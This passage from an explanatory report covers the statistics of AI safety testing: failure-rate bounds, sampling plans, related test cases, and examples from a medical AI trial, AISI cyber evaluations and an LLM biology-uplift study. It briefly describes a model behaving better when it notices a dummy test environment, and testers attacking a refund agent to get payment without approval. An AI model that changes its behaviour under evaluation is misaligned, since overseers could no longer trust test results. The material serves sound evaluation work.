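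Kaur takes 100,000 independent cases as the most that anyone could feasibly run. If a test of that size finds no failures, it rules out failure rates above about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. No feasible test can rule out a lower rate with the same confidence. This limit is an assumption about budgets, and automated tests keep getting cheaper, so a rich laboratory might exceed it. But the laboratory would then have to write hundreds of thousands of requests that really differ from one another. And if its scorer wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, people would have to read about 6,000 transcripts from a test of 300,000 before the laboratory could report that it found no failures.

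Even a sample that meets the 95% standard may be weaker evidence than people expect. Kaur measures evidence by how much more likely a result is if the model is acceptable than if it isn't. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a control fails 1% of the time or only 0.5%, and considers the two equally likely beforehand. A sample of 299 cases with no failures is about 4.5 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which still leaves an 18% chance that the rate is 1%. If wrongly accepting the control would be 100 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, Kaur's rule requires odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the lower rate, which would take 915 cases with no failures.

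Kaur also claims that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true for the same two rates and 520 requests, but easy to misread. One failure in 520 is a rate of about 0.2%, lower than both 1% and 0.5%, so it also favors the better control, though less strongly than a clean result does. Acceptance numbers above zero make sense because a large sample with one failure can still be evidence that a control works well.

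When failures are too rare to find by drawing ordinary cases, the reviewer can look for a procedure that makes them more likely to appear. Kaur gives an invented example of a skilled attacker who succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A single failed attack is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. With ordinary test requests, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to favor a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 as strongly. But if the attacker succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, a failed attack is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model, which is weak evidence. An attacker's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message builds on the last.

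The retailer could try this by hiring a tester to trick the agent into paying without approval. It would first have the tester attack two copies, one with a deliberately weakened approval step and one known to be sound. Without both success rates, the retailer can't tell whether an attack failed because the control is good or because the tester is poor. The comparison covers only the weakness the retailer planted, so a control with a different flaw might still pass the test.

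Kaur concludes that other kinds of evidence are needed when the failure rate that matters is too low for any of these tests to detect. Such evidence is fairly easy to get for refunds. The retailer can change its payment software to reject any refund above $500 without a valid approval code from a member of staff. An engineer can then read the source code for this check and try to get an unapproved refund past it. The result won't depend on how often the agent asks for approval.

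## Balancing the risk of passing a bad control against failing a good one

A reviewer who tests 59 refunds and allows no failures has about a 5% chance of passing a control that fails 5% of the time. But if the retailer repairs the agent and cuts its failure rate to 1%, the control still has only a 55% chance of passing. If the reviewer tests 153 refunds and allows up to three failures, the chance of passing the bad control is still about 5%, and the chance of passing the repaired one rises to about 93%.

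### The chance of a pass at each failure rate

An operating characteristic (OC) curve shows the chance that a control passes a particular test at each true failure rate. It comes from acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects some items from a batch to decide whether to accept the rest.

Each point on the curve is the sum of the chances of every number of failures the plan allows. With 153 refunds and a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures is 21.5%, of one 33.2%, of two 25.5% and of three 13.0%, which add up to about 93%.

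| True failure rate | Chance of a pass with 59 cases, none allowed | Chance of a pass with 153 cases, three allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 93% |
| 2% | 30% | 63% |
| 3% | 17% | 32% |
| 4% | 9% | 14% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

A perfect test would pass every control below the tolerable rate and fail every control at or above it. Sampling can't do that, but a larger sample with a suitable acceptance number comes closer. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives an example plan that also allows three failures, but in only 52 cases. Under that plan, a control that fails 5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of passing.

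Engineers usually choose a plan by fixing two points on the curve. STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), a report for people who test US military equipment, gives an example of a plan that tests 86 items and allows 12 failures. The buyer has about a 10% chance of rejecting a batch in which 10% of items are defective, and about a 10% chance of accepting one in which 20% are. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk, after the party each mistake harms.

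The retailer could require at most a 10% chance of failing a control with a 1% failure rate and at most a 5% chance of passing one with a 5% failure rate. A plan that uses 124 cases and allows two failures meets the second requirement but would fail the 1% control about 13% of the time. The smallest plan that meets both requirements uses 153 cases and allows three failures.

### Two reviewers with the same plan

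Suppose two reviewers use the same plan, score every case correctly and draw their samples independently. If each has a chance P of passing the control, both pass it with probability P × P, and both fail it with probability (1 − P) × (1 − P). So

chance that they agree = P² + (1 − P)²

They agree about 87% of the time when P is 0.93, but only about 51% of the time when P is 0.55, which is barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. The table applies the formula to both plans and to a much larger one, which allows 31 failures in 835 cases. The larger plan also has about a 5% chance of passing a control that fails at the tolerable rate of 5%, but it passes one that fails at a rate of 3% about 90% of the time.

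| True failure rate | Agreement with 59 cases | Agreement with 153 cases | Agreement with 835 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 51% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 58% | 54% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 72% | 56% | 82% |
| 4% | 84% | 77% | 53% |
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Two reviewers who avoid the 25-against-100 mismatch by sharing a plan can still reach opposite verdicts. Every plan has a failure rate at which a control is equally likely to pass or fail, and at that rate the reviewers agree only half the time. The rate is about 1.2% with 59 cases, 2.4% with 153 and 3.8% with 835. A larger sample narrows the range of failure rates that cause disagreement and moves it closer to the tolerable rate, but never removes it.

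Reviewers who agree more often don't always reach better verdicts. At a failure rate of 3%, two reviewers who each use 59 cases agree more often than two who each use 153, but mostly because the two with 59 cases both fail a control whose failure rate is below the limit.

If 835 transcripts are too many to read, the reviewers could share one sample, so that they could disagree only about scoring. However, their agreement would no longer show that the sample was typical, because an unlucky draw would mislead them both. If each had planned to test 153 cases, they should pool them into one sample of 306 and allow eight failures. A control that fails 2% of the time would then pass about 84% of the time, up from 63% with separate samples.

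The retailer could also allow a third verdict, "undecided". With 153 cases, the control might pass with three failures or fewer, fail with 13 or more, and remain undecided in between. Thirteen is the smallest number of failures that gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is above 5%. Under this rule, fewer than one pair of reviewers in 200 would split between pass and fail, whatever the control's true failure rate. But a control with a true failure rate of 3% would end up undecided about two-thirds of the time, so the plan has to state what happens after an undecided result.

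If an undecided verdict leads to a second sample of 153 under the same rule, the chance of passing a control at 5% rises from about 5% to 9%, because the control can pass on either sample. The retailer can keep the overall chance at 5% by using a stricter pass condition in both rounds. Until the control passes, the agent shouldn't pay large refunds on its own.

Zhu and Chang also allowed a third verdict in their test of a monitoring program, where each research hypothesis could pass, fail or be "not estimable". A good result on one measure could not make up for a bad result on another. "Not estimable" differs from the retailer's "undecided" verdict, where the reviewer has an estimate but can't tell which side of the limit the true rate is on.

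### What each mistake costs

A false fail usually means extra work for a financial auditor, and PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, treats it as a matter of audit efficiency. The retailer, however, could spend weeks searching for a fault that doesn't exist.

Kaur gives a rule for weighing the two errors. Let L be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail. Passing is the cheaper choice on average if

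(chance the control is bad) × (cost of a false pass) ≤ (chance it is good) × (cost of a false fail)

or, equivalently, if the odds that the control is bad are at most 1/L. These odds are the odds before the test, multiplied by how many times as likely the result is with a bad control as with a good one. If O₀ stands for the odds before the test, the reviewer should pass the control only if that multiplier is at most

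1 / (L × O₀)

Suppose the retailer assumes the control is either good and fails 1% of the time, or bad and fails 5% of the time. At $150 per unapproved refund and 4,000 large refunds a quarter, the bad control costs $24,000 a quarter more than the good one. If a false fail costs $8,000 in engineers' time, L is 3. The table shows how strongly each result from 153 cases favours the good control.

| Failures in 153 cases | Times as likely with the good control as with the bad one |
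|---|---|
| 0 | 550 |
| 1 | 106 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.75 |

If the retailer thinks before the test that the control is equally likely to be good or bad, it should pass the control only on a result at least three times as likely from a good control as from a bad one. Three failures meet this requirement and four don't, so an acceptance number of three suits these costs. If a false pass were ten times as expensive as a false fail, the retailer could allow only two failures, and at 100 times only one. The limit would also be two if L were 3 but three in four similar controls had turned out to be bad.

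*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) states the same rule as a probability. A factory should approve a process if the probability that it is inadequate is at most the cost of a false rejection divided by the combined cost of a false rejection and a false approval. For the retailer, that limit is 8,000 / (24,000 + 8,000), or 25%. After three failures in 153 cases, the probability that the control is bad is about 20%, so the control passes. After four failures, the probability is about 57%, so the control fails.

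That 20% depends on the odds assumed before the test, unlike the plan's 5% false-pass risk. Two reviewers working alone might estimate those odds very differently and arrive at different acceptance numbers, so the retailer has to put the odds and costs in the plan.

A strict cost ratio requires many more test cases when failures are rarer. At a cost ratio of 100, Kaur's rule required 915 clean cases to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%. It would require 9,204 to favour 0.05% over 0.1%, and 92,097 to favour 0.005% over 0.01%.

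When a pass condition has too many parts for a simple formula, a reviewer can estimate the risks by simulating the test thousands of times at each failure rate and counting the passes. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses simulation to compare rules for approving manufacturing processes by their false approvals, false rejections and expected loss. The retailer could simulate its own test to see how its separate rule on refunds above $10,000 changes the chance of a pass.

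### A medical device with two preset limits

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its maker, IDx, funded the trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised on the design. The program can miss patients who have the disease or wrongly refer patients who don't, so the trial set a limit for each error. IDx-DR had to show a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it flags) above 75% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears) above 77.5%, each at a one-sided confidence level of 97.5%.

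The researchers planned for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and wanted at least an 85% chance of clearing each limit if the true values were that high. For sensitivity, the standard formula is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.036 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.75)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 97.5% confidence level and the 1.036 from the 85% chance of success. The square roots measure how much results would vary at the limit and at the expected value. The formula gives 149 patients with the disease. The plan called for 682 patients without the disease, because the gap between 77.5% and 82.5% is half as wide as the gap for patients with it.

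By the same formula, 682 patients give about a 90% chance of clearing the specificity limit. IDx-DR had to clear both limits, so if the planned values were exactly right, its chance of success was about 0.85 × 0.90, or 77%. Adding a second limit to a pass condition makes false fails more likely, and a larger sample may be needed to compensate.

In the trial, IDx-DR correctly flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease and correctly cleared 556 of 621 without it. The planned statistical model gave a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%). After a correction for the extra high-risk patients the trial had recruited, specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both intervals were entirely above the limits, so the program passed.

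The trial's abstract presents the sensitivity as exceeding a target of 85%. The estimate does, but its interval extends below 85%, so the trial didn't show that the true sensitivity was that high. Of 198 cases, about 161 correct flags would have been enough to show a sensitivity above 75%, and about 179 would have been needed to show one above 85%. The actual count was 173, which is enough for 75% but not for 85%. Readers can tell that the 75% test applied because the methods section gives 75% as the limit and 85% as the value used for planning.

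The researchers also checked how much missing data could matter. Forty patients had no complete reference diagnosis from the expert readers. When the researchers assumed the program was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, all of it still above 75%. An outside firm locked the program before the trial and held the results, and nobody analysed them early.

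The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first diagnostic AI in any medical specialty that could work without a doctor interpreting the images. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the agency cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020 based on its own pivotal trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a newer version of IDx-DR, again with FDA advice on the endpoints and statistical tests. The researchers registered the plan on 29 March, 26 days after they began enrolling patients. In August 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues) reported three pivotal studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. Makers of these devices have thus kept running prospective trials, which test a system on newly recruited patients instead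 of old images.

### Why comparing two systems takes more cases

IDx-DR had to exceed fixed thresholds. If the retailer switches to a newer model, it may instead want to know whether the new agent skips approval less often than the old one. This comparison takes more cases than a test against a fixed threshold because the reviewer has to estimate two failure rates, each with its own sampling error.

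Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it is real. For 80% power and a one-sided 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases needed for each system is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 cases per system, or 4,670 if the test looks for a change in either direction. The retailer pays 4,000 large refunds a quarter, so it would have to score nearly every large refund from two quarters to confirm that the new agent had halved the failure rate.

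By contrast, 299 cases without a failure are enough to show that a single system fails less than 1% of the time. But a test that small would usually reject a control that fails 0.5% of the time, which has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes roughly 1,940 cases, with 12 failures allowed. Comparing two systems still takes nearly twice as many cases for each system, and almost four times as many in total.

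Kaur also estimates that a laboratory using the 520 requests in AdvBench would detect a halving of its model's rate of harmful answers, from 1% to 0.5%, only 22.6% of the time. With the largest set Kaur examined, of 2,100 items, it would detect the change 59.3% of the time. Running the same requests on both models can help if the models tend to fail on the same ones, because the reviewer can then focus on the requests where the results differ.

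Tests of what AI systems can do often compare results from small numbers of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model.

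The completion rate doubled, but with only ten attempts per checkpoint, the increase could plausibly be due to chance. The 95% intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get six or more of those nine about 18% of the time. Detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power would take about 31 attempts per checkpoint by the formula above.

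AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never completed it. AISI also warns against treating any single benchmark result as precise. Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can carry out the whole attack, since that takes only one completed run. But if AISI had a rule requiring extra safeguards when a new checkpoint is "significantly better" at the first simulation, the doubling from 3 to 6 completed runs wouldn't trigger it.

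### What a trial with nine successes can rule out

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison that still had too little data for its main question, whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of tasks with harmless materials. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

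The main endpoint was completing three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people in each group. But the tasks proved much harder than pilot work had suggested, and Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered. They calculate that, at the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate to about 12%, and tripling them would have raised it to about 17%.

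Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 of the 77 people in the group with language models (17%) would have had to succeed for a significant result on the one-sided Fisher's exact test the researchers used. The test would have had 80% power only if the true completion rate with the models was about 20%, three times the rate without them, or slightly higher because Fisher's test is strict with small counts. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same power would take about 250 people in each group.

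The trial therefore can't rule out a large effect on the main endpoint. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Some of the other results favour the models. In the group with the models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of significance. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Newer models may help more than those of mid-2025.

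Suppose a laboratory had promised extra safeguards if a trial like this one found a significant benefit from its model. This trial did not find one, so the laboratory could release the model without them, and a smaller trial would have been even more likely to miss a real benefit. A better rule would waive the safeguards only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio were below 2. In this trial it was 2.62, so the safeguards would still be required.

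The better rule also needs a much larger trial. At a completion rate of 6.6%, the laboratory would need roughly 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of meeting the rule, even if the model made no difference. At the 18.8% the researchers had expected, about 140 per group would be enough. A larger pilot to measure the completion rate could therefore keep the laboratory from running an eight-week trial too small to settle the question.

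## Test cases that are related to one another or unlike real use

The sample sizes so far assume that the cases are unrelated and come from the population the verdict is about, which is often untrue of constructed cases. Suppose the retailer wants to show that its agent skips approval on fewer than 1% of constructed refund requests, which takes 299 cases without a failure. To save work, an employee writes 30 templates, such as "My PRODUCT arrived broken and I want AMOUNT back", and a program fills in each one ten times. The agent handles all 300 prompts properly. By the zero-failure formula, the retailer can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but it has tested the agent on only 30 kinds of request.

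### What 300 related prompts are worth

Suppose the agent always skips approval on 5% of the templates an employee might write, whatever the product or amount, and never on the others. The chance that 30 templates include none of the bad ones is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. Testing ten versions of each template doesn't lower that chance. With 300 unrelated requests, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in five million.

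Prompts from the same template usually resemble one another less than that. The design effect, which Leslie Kish proposed for household surveys, is the factor by which related cases reduce the information in a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, or the average if it varies. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between templates. It is 0 if two prompts from one template are no more likely to have the same outcome than any other two, and 1 if they always do. The effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by the design effect. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 unrelated ones. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and they are equivalent to about 81.

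Correlations of this size occur in practice. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, asks each of 250 questions in ten languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the standard error of MGSM scores, the usual measure of chance variation in an estimate, was 1.88 times as large after accounting for the repeated questions. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 items carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a ρ of 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, which made its 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones.

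Adding versions of the same templates soon stops helping, because the effective number of prompts can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.3, prompts made from 30 templates can't give more information than 100 unrelated prompts. If the employee instead wrote 100 templates and the program filled in each one three times, the 300 prompts would give as much information as about 188 unrelated ones.

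Whether a test with related cases needs the correction depends on how the cases are drawn, not on correlation alone. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites this general principle. Suppose the approval software went down one afternoon last quarter and 60 refunds went out unapproved. Those failures are closely related, but a reviewer who draws individual refunds at random from the full list is as likely to find them as if they were scattered over the quarter. A reviewer who picks five days at random and reads every refund from those days could miss the whole afternoon, so that test needs the correction.

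Comparisons between two agents can be an exception too. If the old and new agents receive the same 300 prompts, a hard template is hard for both, so comparing them within each template removes the variation caused by template difficulty. *Who Gets Named* therefore leaves the design effect out of its comparisons between models, because that correction would go in the wrong direction.

### From an effective number to an upper bound

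The effective number is useful for planning. If the retailer expects a ρ of 0.1 and wants the equivalent of 299 unrelated prompts, it needs about 569 prompts (299 × 1.9), or 57 templates with ten versions each. Kaur advises against putting the effective number into the exact formula for the upper bound after a clean test, as though the agent had handled 158 unrelated prompts. The exact interval is defined for a whole number of independent cases, and 157.9 is not a whole number. The design effect also describes how much an estimate varies, which doesn't determine how often a sample comes out clean.

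A beta-binomial model calculates that chance directly. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve over rates from 0 to 1) with an average of p and a spread set by ρ. For prompts from one template,

chance that prompt j succeeds if all earlier ones did = 1 − p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + (j − 1)ρ)

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, the first prompt has a 95% chance of success. If it succeeds, the template is probably one of the easier ones, so the second has a 96.5% chance. If the first nine succeed, the tenth has about a 99% chance. Multiplying the ten chances gives the probability that one template produces no failures, and raising the result to the power of 30 gives the probability that the whole test produces none. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this last probability 5%.

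| How the reviewer treats 300 clean prompts from 30 templates | Upper bound if ρ = 0.1 | Upper bound if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| As 300 unrelated cases | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| With a beta-binomial model | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| With the effective number in the exact formula | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Each template as a single case | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Here the effective number gives a bound that is too high, at least if the beta-binomial model is right, but that model assumes a particular spread of failure rates. If a few templates fail about a third of the time and the rest never fail, ρ can still be 0.3, and the bound is about 3.1% instead of 2.3%. The bound in the last row is much higher because it assumes nothing about ρ, only that the templates are unrelated.

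The retailer also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the outcomes don't vary. It has to take a value from an earlier test that had failures, or write a cautious one into the plan. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) addresses the same problem in US health surveys, where the effective sample size is undefined if a survey finds no cases. Its rule is to use the actual sample size and have a person review the estimate before publication. If the retailer used its actual sample size, it would get the 1.0% in the first row again, so a cautious ρ is safer.

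Survey statisticians routinely put effective numbers into interval formulas when they have found some cases, and this can work well. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a program that labels texts correctly 90% of the time, with a ρ of about 0.1 and roughly 30 texts from each of 20 people. One simple type of 95% interval contained the true rate in 93.0% of simulations when it used the effective number, and in 94.7% after a further correction for having only 20 people. However, Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, simulated clustered surveys and found that every type of interval they tried, including the exact one, contained the true rate too rarely when it relied on a simple estimate of the effective number. They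 attribute this mainly to the uncertainty in that estimate. They also excluded every sample with no estimated variation, so their results don't cover a clean test.

Kaur recommends reporting both the exact interval for the actual counts and an interval from a model that allows for related cases. The retailer would report 1.0% and 2.3%, along with the ρ it assumed.

### What mixed models changed in NIST's analysis

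When a test produces a reasonable number of failures, a mixed model can estimate the failure rate and the differences between templates together. In its simplest form,

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ

where pᵢ is the failure rate on template i, μ sets the level for a typical template, and uᵢ is the amount by which template i differs from it. The model usually assumes that the uᵢ follow a bell curve, and estimates how wide the curve is. A reviewer can add terms for anything else that might matter, such as the customer's language.

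Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). They treated each question as a source of variation, much as the retailer would treat a template. For generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all questions like those in the benchmark, the mixed models gave estimates similar to plain averages but with narrower intervals.

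Allowing for related prompts made the retailer's bound worse because its first method wrongly treated 300 prompts as unrelated. Keller and colleagues, by contrast, compared their mixed models with averages that already allowed for the choice of questions. The mixed models gained precision by assuming more about how difficulty varies, and NIST says evaluators can check some of those assumptions against the data. Plain methods can also overstate uncertainty. For accuracy on the fixed set of questions, the simplest formula gave intervals that were much too wide.

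The models also showed where the variation came from. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin task, a model's results on any one question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. On the fallacies task, results on the same question varied more from run to run. This difference matters for a control because, as researchers at Princeton University point out, a developer can target an agent's failures if they always occur on the same tasks, but not if they occur unpredictably. An agent that skips approval on 5% of runs might skip it every time on 15 of 300 requests, which an engineer can read, or in one run out of 20 on every request.

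Thirty templates is a small number for these methods. Many evaluators instead use clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends and which require less modelling. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, because with fewer groups the standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

### Several responses to one prompt

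Repeated responses to one prompt are related, just as prompts from one template are. Miller advises evaluators to average the responses to each question and calculate the uncertainty across questions, because pooling all the responses would treat them as independent. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran each prompt under several settings and used a mixed model with a separate level for each prompt.

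Repetition does make an estimate more precise, up to a limit. If each of n questions gets K responses, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

Increasing K shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, where questions of every difficulty are equally common, a second response to each question cuts the total variance by a third and four responses cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. Lowering the model's temperature to make its responses more alike does not solve this problem, and in another of his examples it triples the variance between questions. The reviewer would also be testing the agent with different settings from those customers use.

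A reader also needs to know whether a published rate refers to prompts or responses. Kaur illustrates this with the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic ran 328 harmful prompts and reported that four of them led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 total. If only those four prompts produced harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% (one harmful response each) and 1.2% (five each). According to the card, one of the four produced harmful responses about half the time.

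Kaur thinks the rate per response is the one that matters in use, because users receive responses. The rate per prompt still matters for users who can keep trying, and a company can report both if it records how many of the five responses to each prompt were harmful. Companies seldom publish such records. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by leading laboratories, Kaur found only one result that included both exact counts for a rate of harmful answers, and none that included how closely related the cases were.

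If a model labels each case five times, its votes may also be related, because it can repeat the same mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measures this with the design effect, calculated separately for cases whose true label is positive and cases whose true label is negative. If the two groups were combined, an accurate scorer's votes would seem highly correlated merely because they were right, since it votes "failure" five times on real failures and "success" five times on successes.

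### An attack session counts once

Suppose the retailer hires three testers to trick the agent into paying without approval. Each sends 100 messages, changing tactics according to the agent's replies, and all three fail. Because the messages in a session depend on earlier replies, each session counts as one case. The retailer therefore has three clean cases, and the 95% upper bound on the share of sessions that would succeed is about 63%. Counting each message as a separate case would give 300 clean cases and a misleading upper bound of 1%. To show that fewer than 5% of sessions would succeed, the retailer needs 59 clean sessions.

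Kaur defines an independent repetition as starting the whole procedure again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from earlier runs. For the refund agent, that requires a new customer account, an agent with no memory of earlier chats, and a tester who hasn't read the other testers' notes. If one tester runs all 59 sessions, the sessions share that tester's habits and blind spots, just as prompts share a template. The result applies only to sessions of similar length with similarly skilled testers. Kaur considers counting each message as a separate case the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse these calculations to its own advantage.

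A single weakness can affect every case in a test. If the agent can tell that the payment system is a dummy and behaves better because of it, it will pass on all 300 prompts for the same reason. Neither the design effect nor a mixed model can detect this, because it affects every case alike. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it notices a test, that strategy limits how much all the results together can reveal. Adding more prompts in the same dummy system won't help, but making the system harder to tell from the real one might.

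### Drawing from real use

Suppose the agent skips approval whenever a customer writes in Spanish. If every test prompt is in English, the test will show no failures, however large it is, but the failure rate in the shop will equal the share of large refunds that customers request in Spanish. Kaur's general point is that a sample with no failures supports a limit on the failure rate only for the population it came from, unless the evaluator assumes some link between that population and another.

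Drawing test cases at random from the retailer's own records requires the weakest assumption, that customers and the agent stay much the same. But the sample will contain few rare, risky cases. If 200 of the 4,000 large refunds involved a customer claiming that a manager had already agreed, a random sample of 200 large refunds would contain about ten of these.

With a stratified draw, the reviewer splits the population into groups and samples each one separately. Say the reviewer draws 100 of the 200 refunds with such a claim and finds 12 failures, then draws 100 of the other 3,800 and finds one. The raw total, 13 failures in 200, is 6.5%, but it greatly overstates the failure rate for the quarter because half the sample comes from the risky group. To correct this, the reviewer multiplies the failures in each group by the number of refunds in the group and divides by the number sampled, which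 is also how Franco and colleagues weight their simulated surveys:

12 × 200/100 + 1 × 3,800/100 = 24 + 38 = 62

That is an estimated 62 failures in 4,000 refunds, or 1.55%.

The single failure among the ordinary refunds counts for 38, so the estimate is less certain than it looks. A cautious upper bound uses a one-sided 97.5% bound for each group, which keeps the chance that either is too low to at most 5%. The bounds are 20.0% for the risky group and 5.45% for the rest, or about 40 and 207 failures. Together these are 6.2% of the quarter's refunds, so the control would not pass under a 5% limit. If the reviewer had drawn 250 ordinary refunds and found only one failure, the overall bound would have been about 3.1%. The plan should therefore set the sample size for each group, as well as the weights and the method for calculating the bound.

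The reviewer can sort the refunds with a program that searches the conversations for words such as "manager". The program will miss some claims, but the weighting still works because those refunds stay in the ordinary group, where the reviewer is equally likely to draw any refund.

### Constructed cases and public prompt sets

A constructed test needs an explicit argument that its cases resemble real ones. The retailer could draw 200 real requests at random and try to match each to one of its 30 templates. If 40 match none of them, the test doesn't cover roughly a fifth of real requests. If the agent failed on every unmatched request, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 22%, even with a bound of 2.3% on the rest. Nobody would expect that many failures, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the unmatched requests. Writing templates for those requests would reduce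 the share that the test leaves out. The retailer can also run some real requests of each type through the test copy of the agent to see whether it fails on them about as often as on the constructed ones.

Reviewers who use public sets of safety prompts have to explain a larger gap between their tests and real use. Kaur compared two of these sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by shared words and by a language model's representation of each sentence. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a model that does well on both hasn't necessarily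 been tested on a broad range of requests.

These distances show that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. The benchmarks may still be good tests of resistance to attack, because their designers meant the prompts to be unusual, and the prompts may closely resemble what real attackers send. A difference in wording also doesn't show how much a model's failure rate would differ. Measuring the distance to real attacks would require a large public collection of them, and Kaur knows of none. The retailer has an advantage here because its own chat logs contain customers' attempts to trick its agent.

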